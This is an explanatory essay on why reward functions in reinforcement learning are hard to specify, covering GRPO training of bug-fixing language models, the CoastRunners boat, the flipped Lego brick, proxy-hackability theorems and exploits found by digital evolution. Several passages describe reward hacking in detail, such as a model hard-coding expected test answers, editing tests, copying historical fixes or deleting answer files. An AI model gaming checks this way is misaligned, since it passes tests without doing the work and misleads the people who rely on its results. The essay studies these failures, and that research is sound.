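# Why reward functions are hard to specify and training environments are hard to repair

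## Rewards, environments and the argument in outline

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a rule gives each attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Researchers used the method on board games, video games and simulated robots long before it worked well on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. AI companies now rely on it for those models too, especially on problems whose answers a program can check.

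The reward function is the rule that computes the numerical reward. It stands in for the intended goal, which is what the designers want done, but it can differ from that goal. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Some researchers prefer the term specification gaming. An exploit is a specific way to hack the reward. How far engineers can prevent exploits, and how much effort a later repair takes, depend on the details of the training loop.

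### The loop, for a robot and for a bug

*Walker2D*, a practice problem in the open-source software library Gymnasium, simulates one of the simplest walking robots. A flat figure with two legs, seven body parts and six hinges has to walk to the right. At each time step, the policy, the learner's current way of choosing actions, receives 17 numbers describing the body's position and speed and returns six numbers between −1 and 1, one twisting force for each hinge. The possible combinations of these six numbers form the action space, the set of actions open to the learner. A physics engine then calculates how the body moves over the next 0.008 seconds.

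The reward for that step is the sum of one point for staying upright and the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. An attempt, called a rollout, ends after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or sooner if the torso sinks too low or tips too far. In a full rollout, a walker that stands still collects about 1,000 points and one that averages a metre per second collects about 2,000. The training algorithm works out which actions led to more reward than expected and shifts the policy towards them, and then the loop repeats. Larger projects run the same loop at a larger scale. In *Kamino* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, a policy for a legged robot with 12 powered joints makes 50 decisions a second in 4,096 simulated worlds at once. The reward is again a weighted sum, with terms for following the commanded speed and keeping a regular gait, and penalties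 for high forces and jerky movement.

A language model that fixes software bugs is trained in the same loop of task, rollout, score and update. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes one such run, which started from the open model Qwen3-32B and used about 4,500 repair tasks from real software projects. Each task comes as a container, an isolated virtual computer that holds a copy of the project with the bug still in it. The model has four tools, which let it run a command, search the files, view or edit a file, and declare the job finished. It can run any command it can write, so nobody could list this action space the way Gymnasium lists six forces.

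When the model signals that it has finished, the environment runs a selection of the project's own tests. Some of them failed because of the bug and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass. If every selected test passes within five minutes, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. This is the only reward for the whole rollout, which may contain dozens of commands and edits. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran in parallel. After 200 updates, the model fixed 42% of the bugs in a standard benchmark on the first attempt, up from 23%.

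### How eight attempts become one update

A score of 1 says little until the algorithm has something to compare it with, since on an easy task every attempt may earn it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network and compared several rollouts of the same task with one another. This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

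advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every piece of text the model produced in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes every piece less likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how its answers are marked. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as coming to resemble "the answers marked as correct" and to resemble the others less.

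Suppose the bug is in a function that converts dates, and the model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail. In some of them the model looks in the wrong file, and in one it finds the right line but mishandles leap years. In the eighth, the model leaves the bug in place and adds a table of expected answers for only the dates in the tests, so every test passes. The scores are seven 0s and a 1, with an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The exploit therefore gets an advantage of about +2.5, and each honest attempt gets about −0.35, including the one that was nearly right.

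The size of the push depends on how many of the group's attempts score. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it, which works out as follows for a group of eight.

| Attempts that score 1 | Advantage of each attempt that scores 1 | Advantage of each attempt that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
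| 8 | 0 | none left |

So an exploit gains most on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. In the bottom row, all eight attempts use the exploit, so their scores are equal, all the advantages are zero, and nothing in the scores pushes the policy back towards a real repair. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at firms that build training environments, note more generally that a group with identical scores gives no signal about which approach works better.

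If one honest attempt had succeeded alongside the exploit, both would have received +1.62. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this happens because training raises the probability of acceptance, which contains no term that separates correct answers from accepted wrong ones. But GRPO does not directly reinforce an exploit that appears in none of the rollouts, however well it would have scored.

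Variants of GRPO change the size of these numbers more than their sign. Together AI's run, for instance, did not divide by the standard deviation, but a lone exploit still comes out above zero and the failures below it. GRPO is still used for this kind of work. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it to train a bug-fixing model on groups of six attempts, and they caution that a patch that passes the tests may not be equivalent to a correct one.

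### Where a flaw can sit

In the date example, the intended goal was a function that converts dates correctly. The reward function was "one point if the selected tests pass". The verifier checks the result and issues the reward, and here it consists of the tests and the script that runs them. The environment is everything the learner acts on during training, including the container, its files and tools, and the verifier. People in the industry use these words more loosely. Barber and Denain found that "environment" sometimes means a single container with one task and sometimes a whole collection.

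A reward function can reward something its designers did not intend, even when the computer calculates the reward perfectly. Until version 5, the walker received the point for staying upright on every step, even when it had already fallen. The error was small because, by default, a fall ends the attempt.

In other cases the rule is sound but the verifier applies it badly. "One point for the correct answer" is a sensible reward for arithmetic, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the true value is 10,000 or more. Checkers also reject correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. A wrongful rejection gives the learner nothing to exploit, but under GRPO it can make the model less likely to give a correct answer, and the answers that do pass face less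 competition. Learned verifiers, which are neural networks that estimate quality, are reputed to be easier to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an early reasoning model, reports using fixed rules for mathematics and code because learned reward models had led to reward hacking in large training runs.

The surroundings can also be at fault. In versions 2 to 4 of the walker, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the right foot slid more easily, and no change to the reward formula would have fixed that. The equivalent for a bug-fixing model is a project folder that still contains the project's later history. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that look up the fix the human developers eventually made. The tests and the patch are then correct, but the model has practised copying a fix instead of working one out, which is what the designers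 wanted it to practise.

The reward function, the verifier and the environment overlap somewhat. Gupta and Joshi list four points at which errors enter the loop: wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the model's answer, the checker itself, and access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. The last belongs to both the verifier and the environment. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of the task specification, just like the reward. An engineer still needs to know where an error is, because its location determines whether to rewrite a formula, add tests or delete files.

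### The boat that did not finish

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a learner on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

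The trained boat settled in an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over three targets, reaching each one just as it reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

The mistake was to use the game's score as the reward. The game counted the points correctly, and the algorithm increased them as intended. The layout of the course made the problem worse by placing three reappearing targets within one turning circle. Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as badly designed reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for steps along the way because the final outcome alone gives it too little to learn from. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best. Moya and colleagues use a formal definition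 from 2022 work by Skalse and others, under which a reward is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the reward while doing worse on the true goal. The boat's reward meets this definition because circling the lagoon scores higher than finishing the course.

A better algorithm would not have solved the problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so accurate specification becomes more important as algorithms improve. In its own account, OpenAI is less worried about proxies in general and acknowledges that easily measured ones often work well.

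### The argument as SemiAnalysis gave it

SemiAnalysis is a subscription newsletter about chips and the AI industry. The argument comes from Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article that appeared there on 8 June 2025 and deals mostly with infrastructure, data and hardware. It first recalls a few exploits, among them a robot arm that flipped a block when it should have stacked it and a language model that edited the tests it was supposed to pass. A single paragraph then makes three claims:

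1. Engineers consistently fail to describe reward functions accurately, or they notice a bug in the environment only after the learner has found it.
2. Many exploits follow "paths that never occurred to the designer to consider".
3. Designers can make changes while training runs, but this is hard for language models. Robotics environments are simpler to adjust "at their current infant stage", whereas language models have vast and complex action spaces, which makes reward hacking much harder to prevent.

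The paragraph gives no measurements, studies or cost figures for these claims. Krakovna and colleagues had already used the block-flipping robot as an example in 2020, and had traced such failures to details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Their article does not compare robots with language models. Patel and AJ also suggest that repair is possible, since a few lines later they credit Anthropic with greatly reducing reward hacking in its Claude 4 models through better environments, clearer reward signals and monitoring.

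The first claim matters only if some gap between the written reward and the intended goal remains after competent effort, since engineers could simply correct ordinary mistakes. The learner must also be able to exploit that gap by producing behaviour that scores better than its honest behaviour. The CoastRunners score met this second condition, but an omission would not meet it if no behaviour the learner could produce would turn it into points.

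The second claim, about foresight, depends partly on how many exploits are surprises. Some surprise everyone who built the environment, while others were known to a designer who failed to block them or thought them too unlikely to address. For the claim to hold, surprises must be common enough that a careful list written before training would still miss many of the exploits that appear during it. The learner must also encounter these exploits, which under GRPO means that at least one rollout must contain the exploit and earn a reward.

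The third claim is a comparison, so it needs evidence about both kinds of learner. Repairs in a robot simulator would have to take little effort in practice, and repairs for a language model would have to take more, measured the same way, whether in engineers' hours, computing time or the number of environments to change. The size of the action space would have to explain the difference. There is at least one rival explanation, because the walker has a single reward formula, while Together AI's run had about 4,500 tasks, each with its own tests. Fixing one exploit would have to leave others within reach, or create new ones, often enough that a few rounds of repair did not solve the problem. The extra effort would also have to persist even when software does much of the finding and fixing.

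## Why a written reward leaves out part of what is wanted

### The brick that landed upside down

One of the exploits Patel and AJ recalled, a robot arm flipping a block, comes from a DeepMind simulation study. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy sets nine speeds at every step, six for the arm's joints and three for the fingers. Each attempt lasts 7.5 seconds.

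Krakovna and colleagues describe the faulty reward in words that amount to this formula:

reward = height of the red brick's bottom face, counted while the arm is not touching the brick

The red brick's bottom face is at height zero when the brick stands on the table, and one brick higher when it sits on the blue brick. But the face is also about one brick high when the red brick lies upside down on the table. Both positions earn roughly the same reward, and turning a brick over takes much less skill than gripping it, carrying it across and lining it up, so the arm learned to flip the brick. Popov and colleagues mention this only in passing, and attribute it to a grasping reward that they had calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick.

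The formula lacked two conditions that the designers took for granted. The red brick's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue brick. A simulator already stores the brick's orientation, so checking that it is upright takes one comparison. Checking alignment takes more steps. In the reward that Popov and colleagues published, the program measures how far the red brick is from the spot it should occupy, converts the result into the blue brick's coordinates because the arm can push the blue brick around, and checks each of the three dimensions against a tolerance. Somebody has to choose those tolerances. If they are too loose, a brick balanced on an edge counts as stacked, and if they are too tight, good attempts get no reward. On a real arm, checking both conditions would also require cameras or sensors to locate the bricks.

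Stricter conditions also make learning harder, because they make the reward rarer. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the agents did not learn the full task. They therefore turned to reward shaping and gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for the finished stack, with bonuses that grew as the hand approached the brick and the brick approached its place. With one version they tried while designing this reward, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. With another, it did not stack the brick at all, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

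So the designers knew what they wanted, and the flip came from rewarding an intermediate step. They later did without such rewards by starting each attempt somewhere along a successful run by an already trained controller. The reward for a finished stack was then enough. This works for stacking because a short test can recognise a finished stack. Even so, the published reward contains no penalty for slamming the arm into the table or knocking the blue brick to the floor. These omissions don't matter in a simulation, but a robot in a kitchen would need a separate penalty for each.

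### The situations a designer has in mind

Designers usually check a reward by watching the behavior it produces in a few familiar settings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory on that habit. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, and chooses a reward that works well on both. When the robot later comes to lava, it drives straight through because the reward contains no penalty for doing so.

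More testing on the original map would not have helped Alice. Without lava on the map, a reward that heavily penalises lava and a reward that ignores it lead to exactly the same route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended goal, and should take into account where the designer tested it. They model the designer like this:

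probability of writing a given reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

A large β means that the designer almost always picks a reward that works well in training. The robot keeps every possible true reward that would explain Alice's choice, including those with a large penalty for lava, and then plans for the worst of them.

The experiments used small grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in the test. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a separate signal for each terrain. It did less well when a classifier labelled every square first, because the classifier knew only dirt, grass and target, and sometimes labelled lava as the target. The designer in these tests was a program. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that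 are valuable, such as a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe reward design as a loop in which the designer writes a reward, meets a case where it fails and rewrites it, sometimes long after deployment. They asked 14 robotics experts to set the weights of six features in the reward for a simulated car changing lanes. When software chose each new traffic scene by calculating which one would reveal most about the intended reward, the experts' rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations than when the scenes were random or simply crowded. In one scene the software found, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a failure that designers would have missed if they had looked for trouble only in heavy traffic.

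### Contracts with missing clauses

Thinking of more situations helps only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that it is usually impossible to write a contract that covers every contingency. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

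Rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. The engineers who write them cannot imagine every circumstance, and providing for each extra one takes time that may not be worth spending. Engineers also leave out qualities they do not know how to measure or teach, just as contracts leave out things that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap deliberately and plan to revise the reward when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

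People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that earns a point per box and loses none for breaking the vase has no reason to avoid it. A general penalty for breaking things would not solve the problem either, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

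Unlike that robot, a language model may start with the right habit, because its training text shows many people being careful with vases. But the GRPO updates described earlier use only the score. If careless attempts move more boxes, they get a higher advantage, and training can gradually weaken the habit.

The comparison with contracts also suggests that strongly rewarding the parts of a job that are easy to measure can make the overall result worse. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that strong pay for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Arriving quickly without crashing is easy to reward, while making room for other drivers is not, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall.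 They argue by analogy and do not measure how often real rewards fail. Their argument is most persuasive about things designers cannot measure, because drafting the reward more carefully would not make those things measurable.

In a 2014 paper, Daniel Dewey argued that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the intended behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. A more general system meets more kinds of situation and can act in more ways in each, so its reward has to be right in more cases. Krakovna and colleagues agree that wrong assumptions become more likely once a task is too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Dewey's principle is an expectation based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it does not specify how quickly the difficulty grows compared with the tools for dealing with it.

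Designers can avoid writing the reward themselves by having people judge results and training a model to predict those judgements. Krakovna and colleagues note that recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. They also describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. The camera image did not show how far the hand was from the object, just as the stacking formula did not capture which way up the brick was.

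### Tasks that fit no Markov reward

Even a perfect designer could not capture some tasks with the usual form of reward. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions). For each of these three kinds, it proves that there are tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward can express.

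One of their examples has two states, two actions and a single unacceptable policy. It could describe a robot that passes two workbenches and can drill a hole at either, but damages its battery if it drills at both. The designer considers it equally good to drill nowhere, only at the left bench or only at the right bench. These three policies earn the same total reward only if drilling at either bench adds nothing. But then drilling at both also adds nothing, so the policy that damages the battery earns the same total as the good ones.

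This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the state records whether the robot has already drilled, a Markov reward can penalise the second hole. Even without that record, a small penalty for every hole is enough if the designer only needs each acceptable policy to score higher than the bad one and doesn't need the acceptable policies to score equally. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Some counterexamples are rather artificial, such as one discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), where the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks that people are more likely to want, such as balancing several objectives or limiting risk, and derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express them.

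This limit matters little for a bug-fixing language model, because a verifier can inspect all the commands and the final state of the files before scoring. The verifier's designers still have to decide what it should look for.

### The right ranking with the wrong distances

A designer who gives up on writing an exact reward might look for a safe proxy, one that can never rise while the true value falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that, under fairly broad conditions, the only useful proxy of this kind is a rescaled version of the true reward.

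A small case shows why. A robot delivers parcels, and each parcel arrives on time (A), arrives late (B) or breaks (C).

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A: always on time | 3 | 3 |
| B: always late | 2 | 1 |
| C: always broken | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the three outcomes correctly. Suppose a robot that is always late starts to rush, so half its parcels arrive on time and half break. The proxy rises from 1 to 1.5, while the true value falls from 2 to 1.5.

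The proxy can also fail when the odds are not even. If rushing succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 3*p* under both the proxy and the true reward. Rushing beats lateness under the proxy whenever *p* is above one-third, but under the true reward only when *p* is above two-thirds, so the proxy favours the wrong choice between those figures. To prevent this, the proxy would have to place lateness two-thirds of the way from a broken parcel to a punctual one, as the true values do. Proxy values of 30 for punctual, 20 for late and 0 for broken would work, and so would 31, 21 and 1. But those proxies rank every policy, mixtures included, as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues call such rewards equivalent and set them aside.

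Their theorem is that if two rewards are not hackable, either they are equivalent or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, as in the boat race. The theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, a finite number of actions (at least two) and Markov rewards. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy and all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own.

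The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is how often the policy takes that action there. Each policy can be treated as a point in space, with these frequencies as its coordinates. The policies that have the same value under one reward lie on a flat sheet, and value rises on one side of it. If the sheets for two rewards tilt differently, then from any point with room around it, moving in some direction raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. This conflict remains even among good policies, because those within any fixed margin of the best score still include an open set, a region where every point has room around it. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies, which almost always take the same action in a given state.

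For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has a safe proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial, provided at least two policies differ in how often they visit some state and action. They illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, where the owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have the bedroom and kitchen clean.

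The safe version stays safe only if the robot makes definite choices. Suppose it can also clean the attic on a random half of the days and do nothing on the rest. The proxy that omits only the kitchen then gives it an average of 0.5 a day for this, compared with 0 for cleaning the kitchen every day, even though the owner values the first behaviour at 0.5 a day and the second at 1.

### When the missing attribute competes with the measured one

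Omitting the kitchen leaves at most one room uncleaned, but other omissions can do far more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied proxies that depend on only some of the features that matter. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimizing such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low under suitable assumptions. The environment must have decreasing marginal utility, so each further gain in a feature is worth less than the one before, and increasing opportunity cost, so each further gain requires giving up more of other things.

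For example, suppose a robot divides ten units of effort between speed and care. Suppose also that the true value is the natural logarithm of speed plus the natural logarithm of care, but the proxy rewards only speed.

| Speed | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Between the second row and the last, speed increases by 11% while the true value drops by 4.5, and the true value keeps dropping as care approaches zero. Most of the damage comes at the end, for very little extra speed. This result assumes that the robot has no effort to spare, so more speed means less care, and that the harm from carelessness has no limit. If that harm were limited, the loss would be too.

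### How specialists write rewards

Driving combines most of these difficulties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what a driving reward would have to measure, including progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. The designer must then combine these measures into one number, but passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would want different weights. The team found no research on measuring how well a reward fits the interests of all these people.

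They examined the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the reward completely, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks. One tests whether the reward ranks two drives as people would. Another calculates how much risk the reward permits and compares this with what people accept. For the parcel robot, this check would show that the proxy permits a two-thirds chance of breakage, while the owner accepts only one-third.

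Most of the published rewards failed the tests in the first three checks, and on some of those tests every reward failed. At least 13 of the 19 included reward shaping, such as extra reward for keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. A failed check shows only that the reward is wrong about some possible drives, but a trained car might never drive that way.

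*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a task whose goal is much easier to state than that of driving. In a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, an agent should spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

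Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for a task involving food and water. The ten who did best would receive a $10 bonus. Still, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one for at least one placement of the food and water. Almost all (97%) added rewards for intermediate states, although the task did not need them.

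One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number seems reasonable for its state alone. But when rewards are added up over time, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking, because it collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

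Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and chose one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also ran a larger experiment without participants, in which they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. They then changed one setting, which controls how much the algorithm discounts later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). Yet in a survey of 24 specialists, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

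The study used one toy task and short sessions. It shows that trained people often write an incorrect reward even when the correct one is simple. It cannot show that goals are impossible to write down, because a correct reward was available throughout.

### When an imperfect reward is good enough

An engineer could accept all this and reply that a reward doesn't need to be perfect, as long as it leads training to a satisfactory policy. Good evidence supports this. Popov and colleagues eventually trained policies that stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, but not in the other four.

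The theorem is compatible with this reply, because it establishes that a harmful switch between policies exists, but not that training would make the switch or that the harm would be large. In the parcel example, an algorithm that keeps raising the proxy ends with a robot that is always on time, if it can find such a policy, and that policy also has the highest true value.

The definition of hackability is also strict. It counts cases where the better behaviour earns little proxy reward, even if training would never have found that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would be worth more than clean dishes and might earn nothing, but nobody would consider this a flaw in the dishwashing reward. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight each conflict by how likely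 it is to arise in training.

The theorem's exact conditions do not hold for a large language model. The model chooses its words by probability, so its policies are mixtures like the rushing robot's. But the network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are texts that could precede the next word, so the weights can produce only a slice of all conceivable policies, too thin to contain an open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a safe proxy exists and one where it does not, but no general rule. The parcel problem can still arise whenever a model can produce the behaviours involved.

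A reward is only ever good enough for a particular learner in particular situations. A set of software tests that worked well for one model may accept wrong patches from a stronger one. A change of layout can also make a reward fail. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 were correct when the food and water were in opposite corners, although the goal and the rules of the game had not changed.

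## Why the exploit is usually one nobody considered

### A hundred readings against a hundred thousand attempts

A designer can inspect only a small part of the behaviour that a reward permits. The participants in the food-and-water study had an hour each, and most judged their rewards one state at a time. Training samples much more of it. Together AI's bug-fixing run made 512 attempts for each of its 200 updates, or 102,400 in all. If an exploit turns up by chance in one attempt out of 10,000, a designer who reads 100 attempts before training has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while the chance that it appears at least once during the run is above 99.99%.

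A designer who sees a model paste in a table of expected answers can change the tests, but the training algorithm reinforces the exploit. After a few updates, the exploit may be common.

The run spread its attempts thinly, with about 23 on each of about 4,500 tasks. If an exploit works on only one task, the chance that it appears there is about 0.2%. But if 1,000 of the tasks each have a different flaw that is equally hard to hit, about two of those flaws should turn up. Nobody can know beforehand which two, so the designer would have to check all 1,000.

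### The option missing from the list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the general problem an unforeseen maximum. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a website that explained ideas of this kind, defines it by comparing two sets of options. Let U be the goal as written and V what the designer actually values. The designer goes through the options that come to mind, finds that option A scores best on U, and sees that A is also good by V. The machine searches a larger set, which contains A but also an option B that the designer never thought of, where

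U(B) > U(A), but V(B) is much lower than V(A)

The designer may have judged A correctly, but was wrong to assume that nothing outside the list scores higher. In the date example, A is an honest repair and B is the table of expected answers. Either can score 1, but the table always passes and an honest repair sometimes fails, so B has the higher expected score.

In Arbital's main example, from a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compression, which means finding ever shorter descriptions of the data it receives. He expected this goal to produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered that it would instead favour building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses, but with the key it shrinks to almost nothing, so each revealed key produces a huge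 gain without teaching the AI anything about the world.

Experts may miss the exploit because, as Arbital suggests, people looking for ways to reach a goal tend to think of normal ways and ways they would like. This conjecture rests on an anecdote, not an experiment, but it fits the stacking task, where anyone who wants one brick on top of another will picture an arm lifting it.

### What a penalty leaves open

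Suppose the designer discovers B and forbids it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the learner will often move to the most similar option the ban does not cover. If B scores 10, a close variant 9.9 and the honest option 6, a penalty on B alone makes the variant the highest-scoring option.

The entry illustrates this with an imaginary AI that has the goal of making people happy and starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for heroin, so the AI plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it looks for a new drug. They penalise the AI for administering any drug, and it considers paying people to administer one. Each new goal is the old goal plus one more penalty, and each time the AI becomes a little more capable, it finds options that the last penalty did not cover.

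The argument depends on three conditions. First, the learner must be searching in some way, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. Second, there must be too many possible actions for anyone to list those neighbours. Tic-tac-toe does not meet this condition, because a designer who dislikes the centre square can check the other eight. Third, the designer must lack an exact test of success. Chess is far too complicated to analyse fully, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so chess programmers do not face an endless series of patches. A bug-fixing model that can run any command and is graded by a handful of tests meets all three conditions.

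Engineers have often patched the score and carried on searching, and some of the best-documented cases predate language models. A commenter named Paul objected on the page that sensible people would never build a system that maximises something minus a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. That may turn out to be true of very advanced systems.

### Falling towers and sleeping programs

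Digital evolution searches for programs or designs by copying candidates, changing the copies at random and breeding from those that score well. The scoring rule plays the same role as a reward function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of results that surprised the people running the search.

In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or move like snakes. Instead he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. GenProg, a program that evolved repairs for faulty software, scored each repair by the tests it passed. When one test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another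 candidate repair deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test script then gave full marks to every candidate. When the researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

Other surprises came from errors in the simulated world. Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the values came out as zero and the simulator treated the stop as perfectly gentle.

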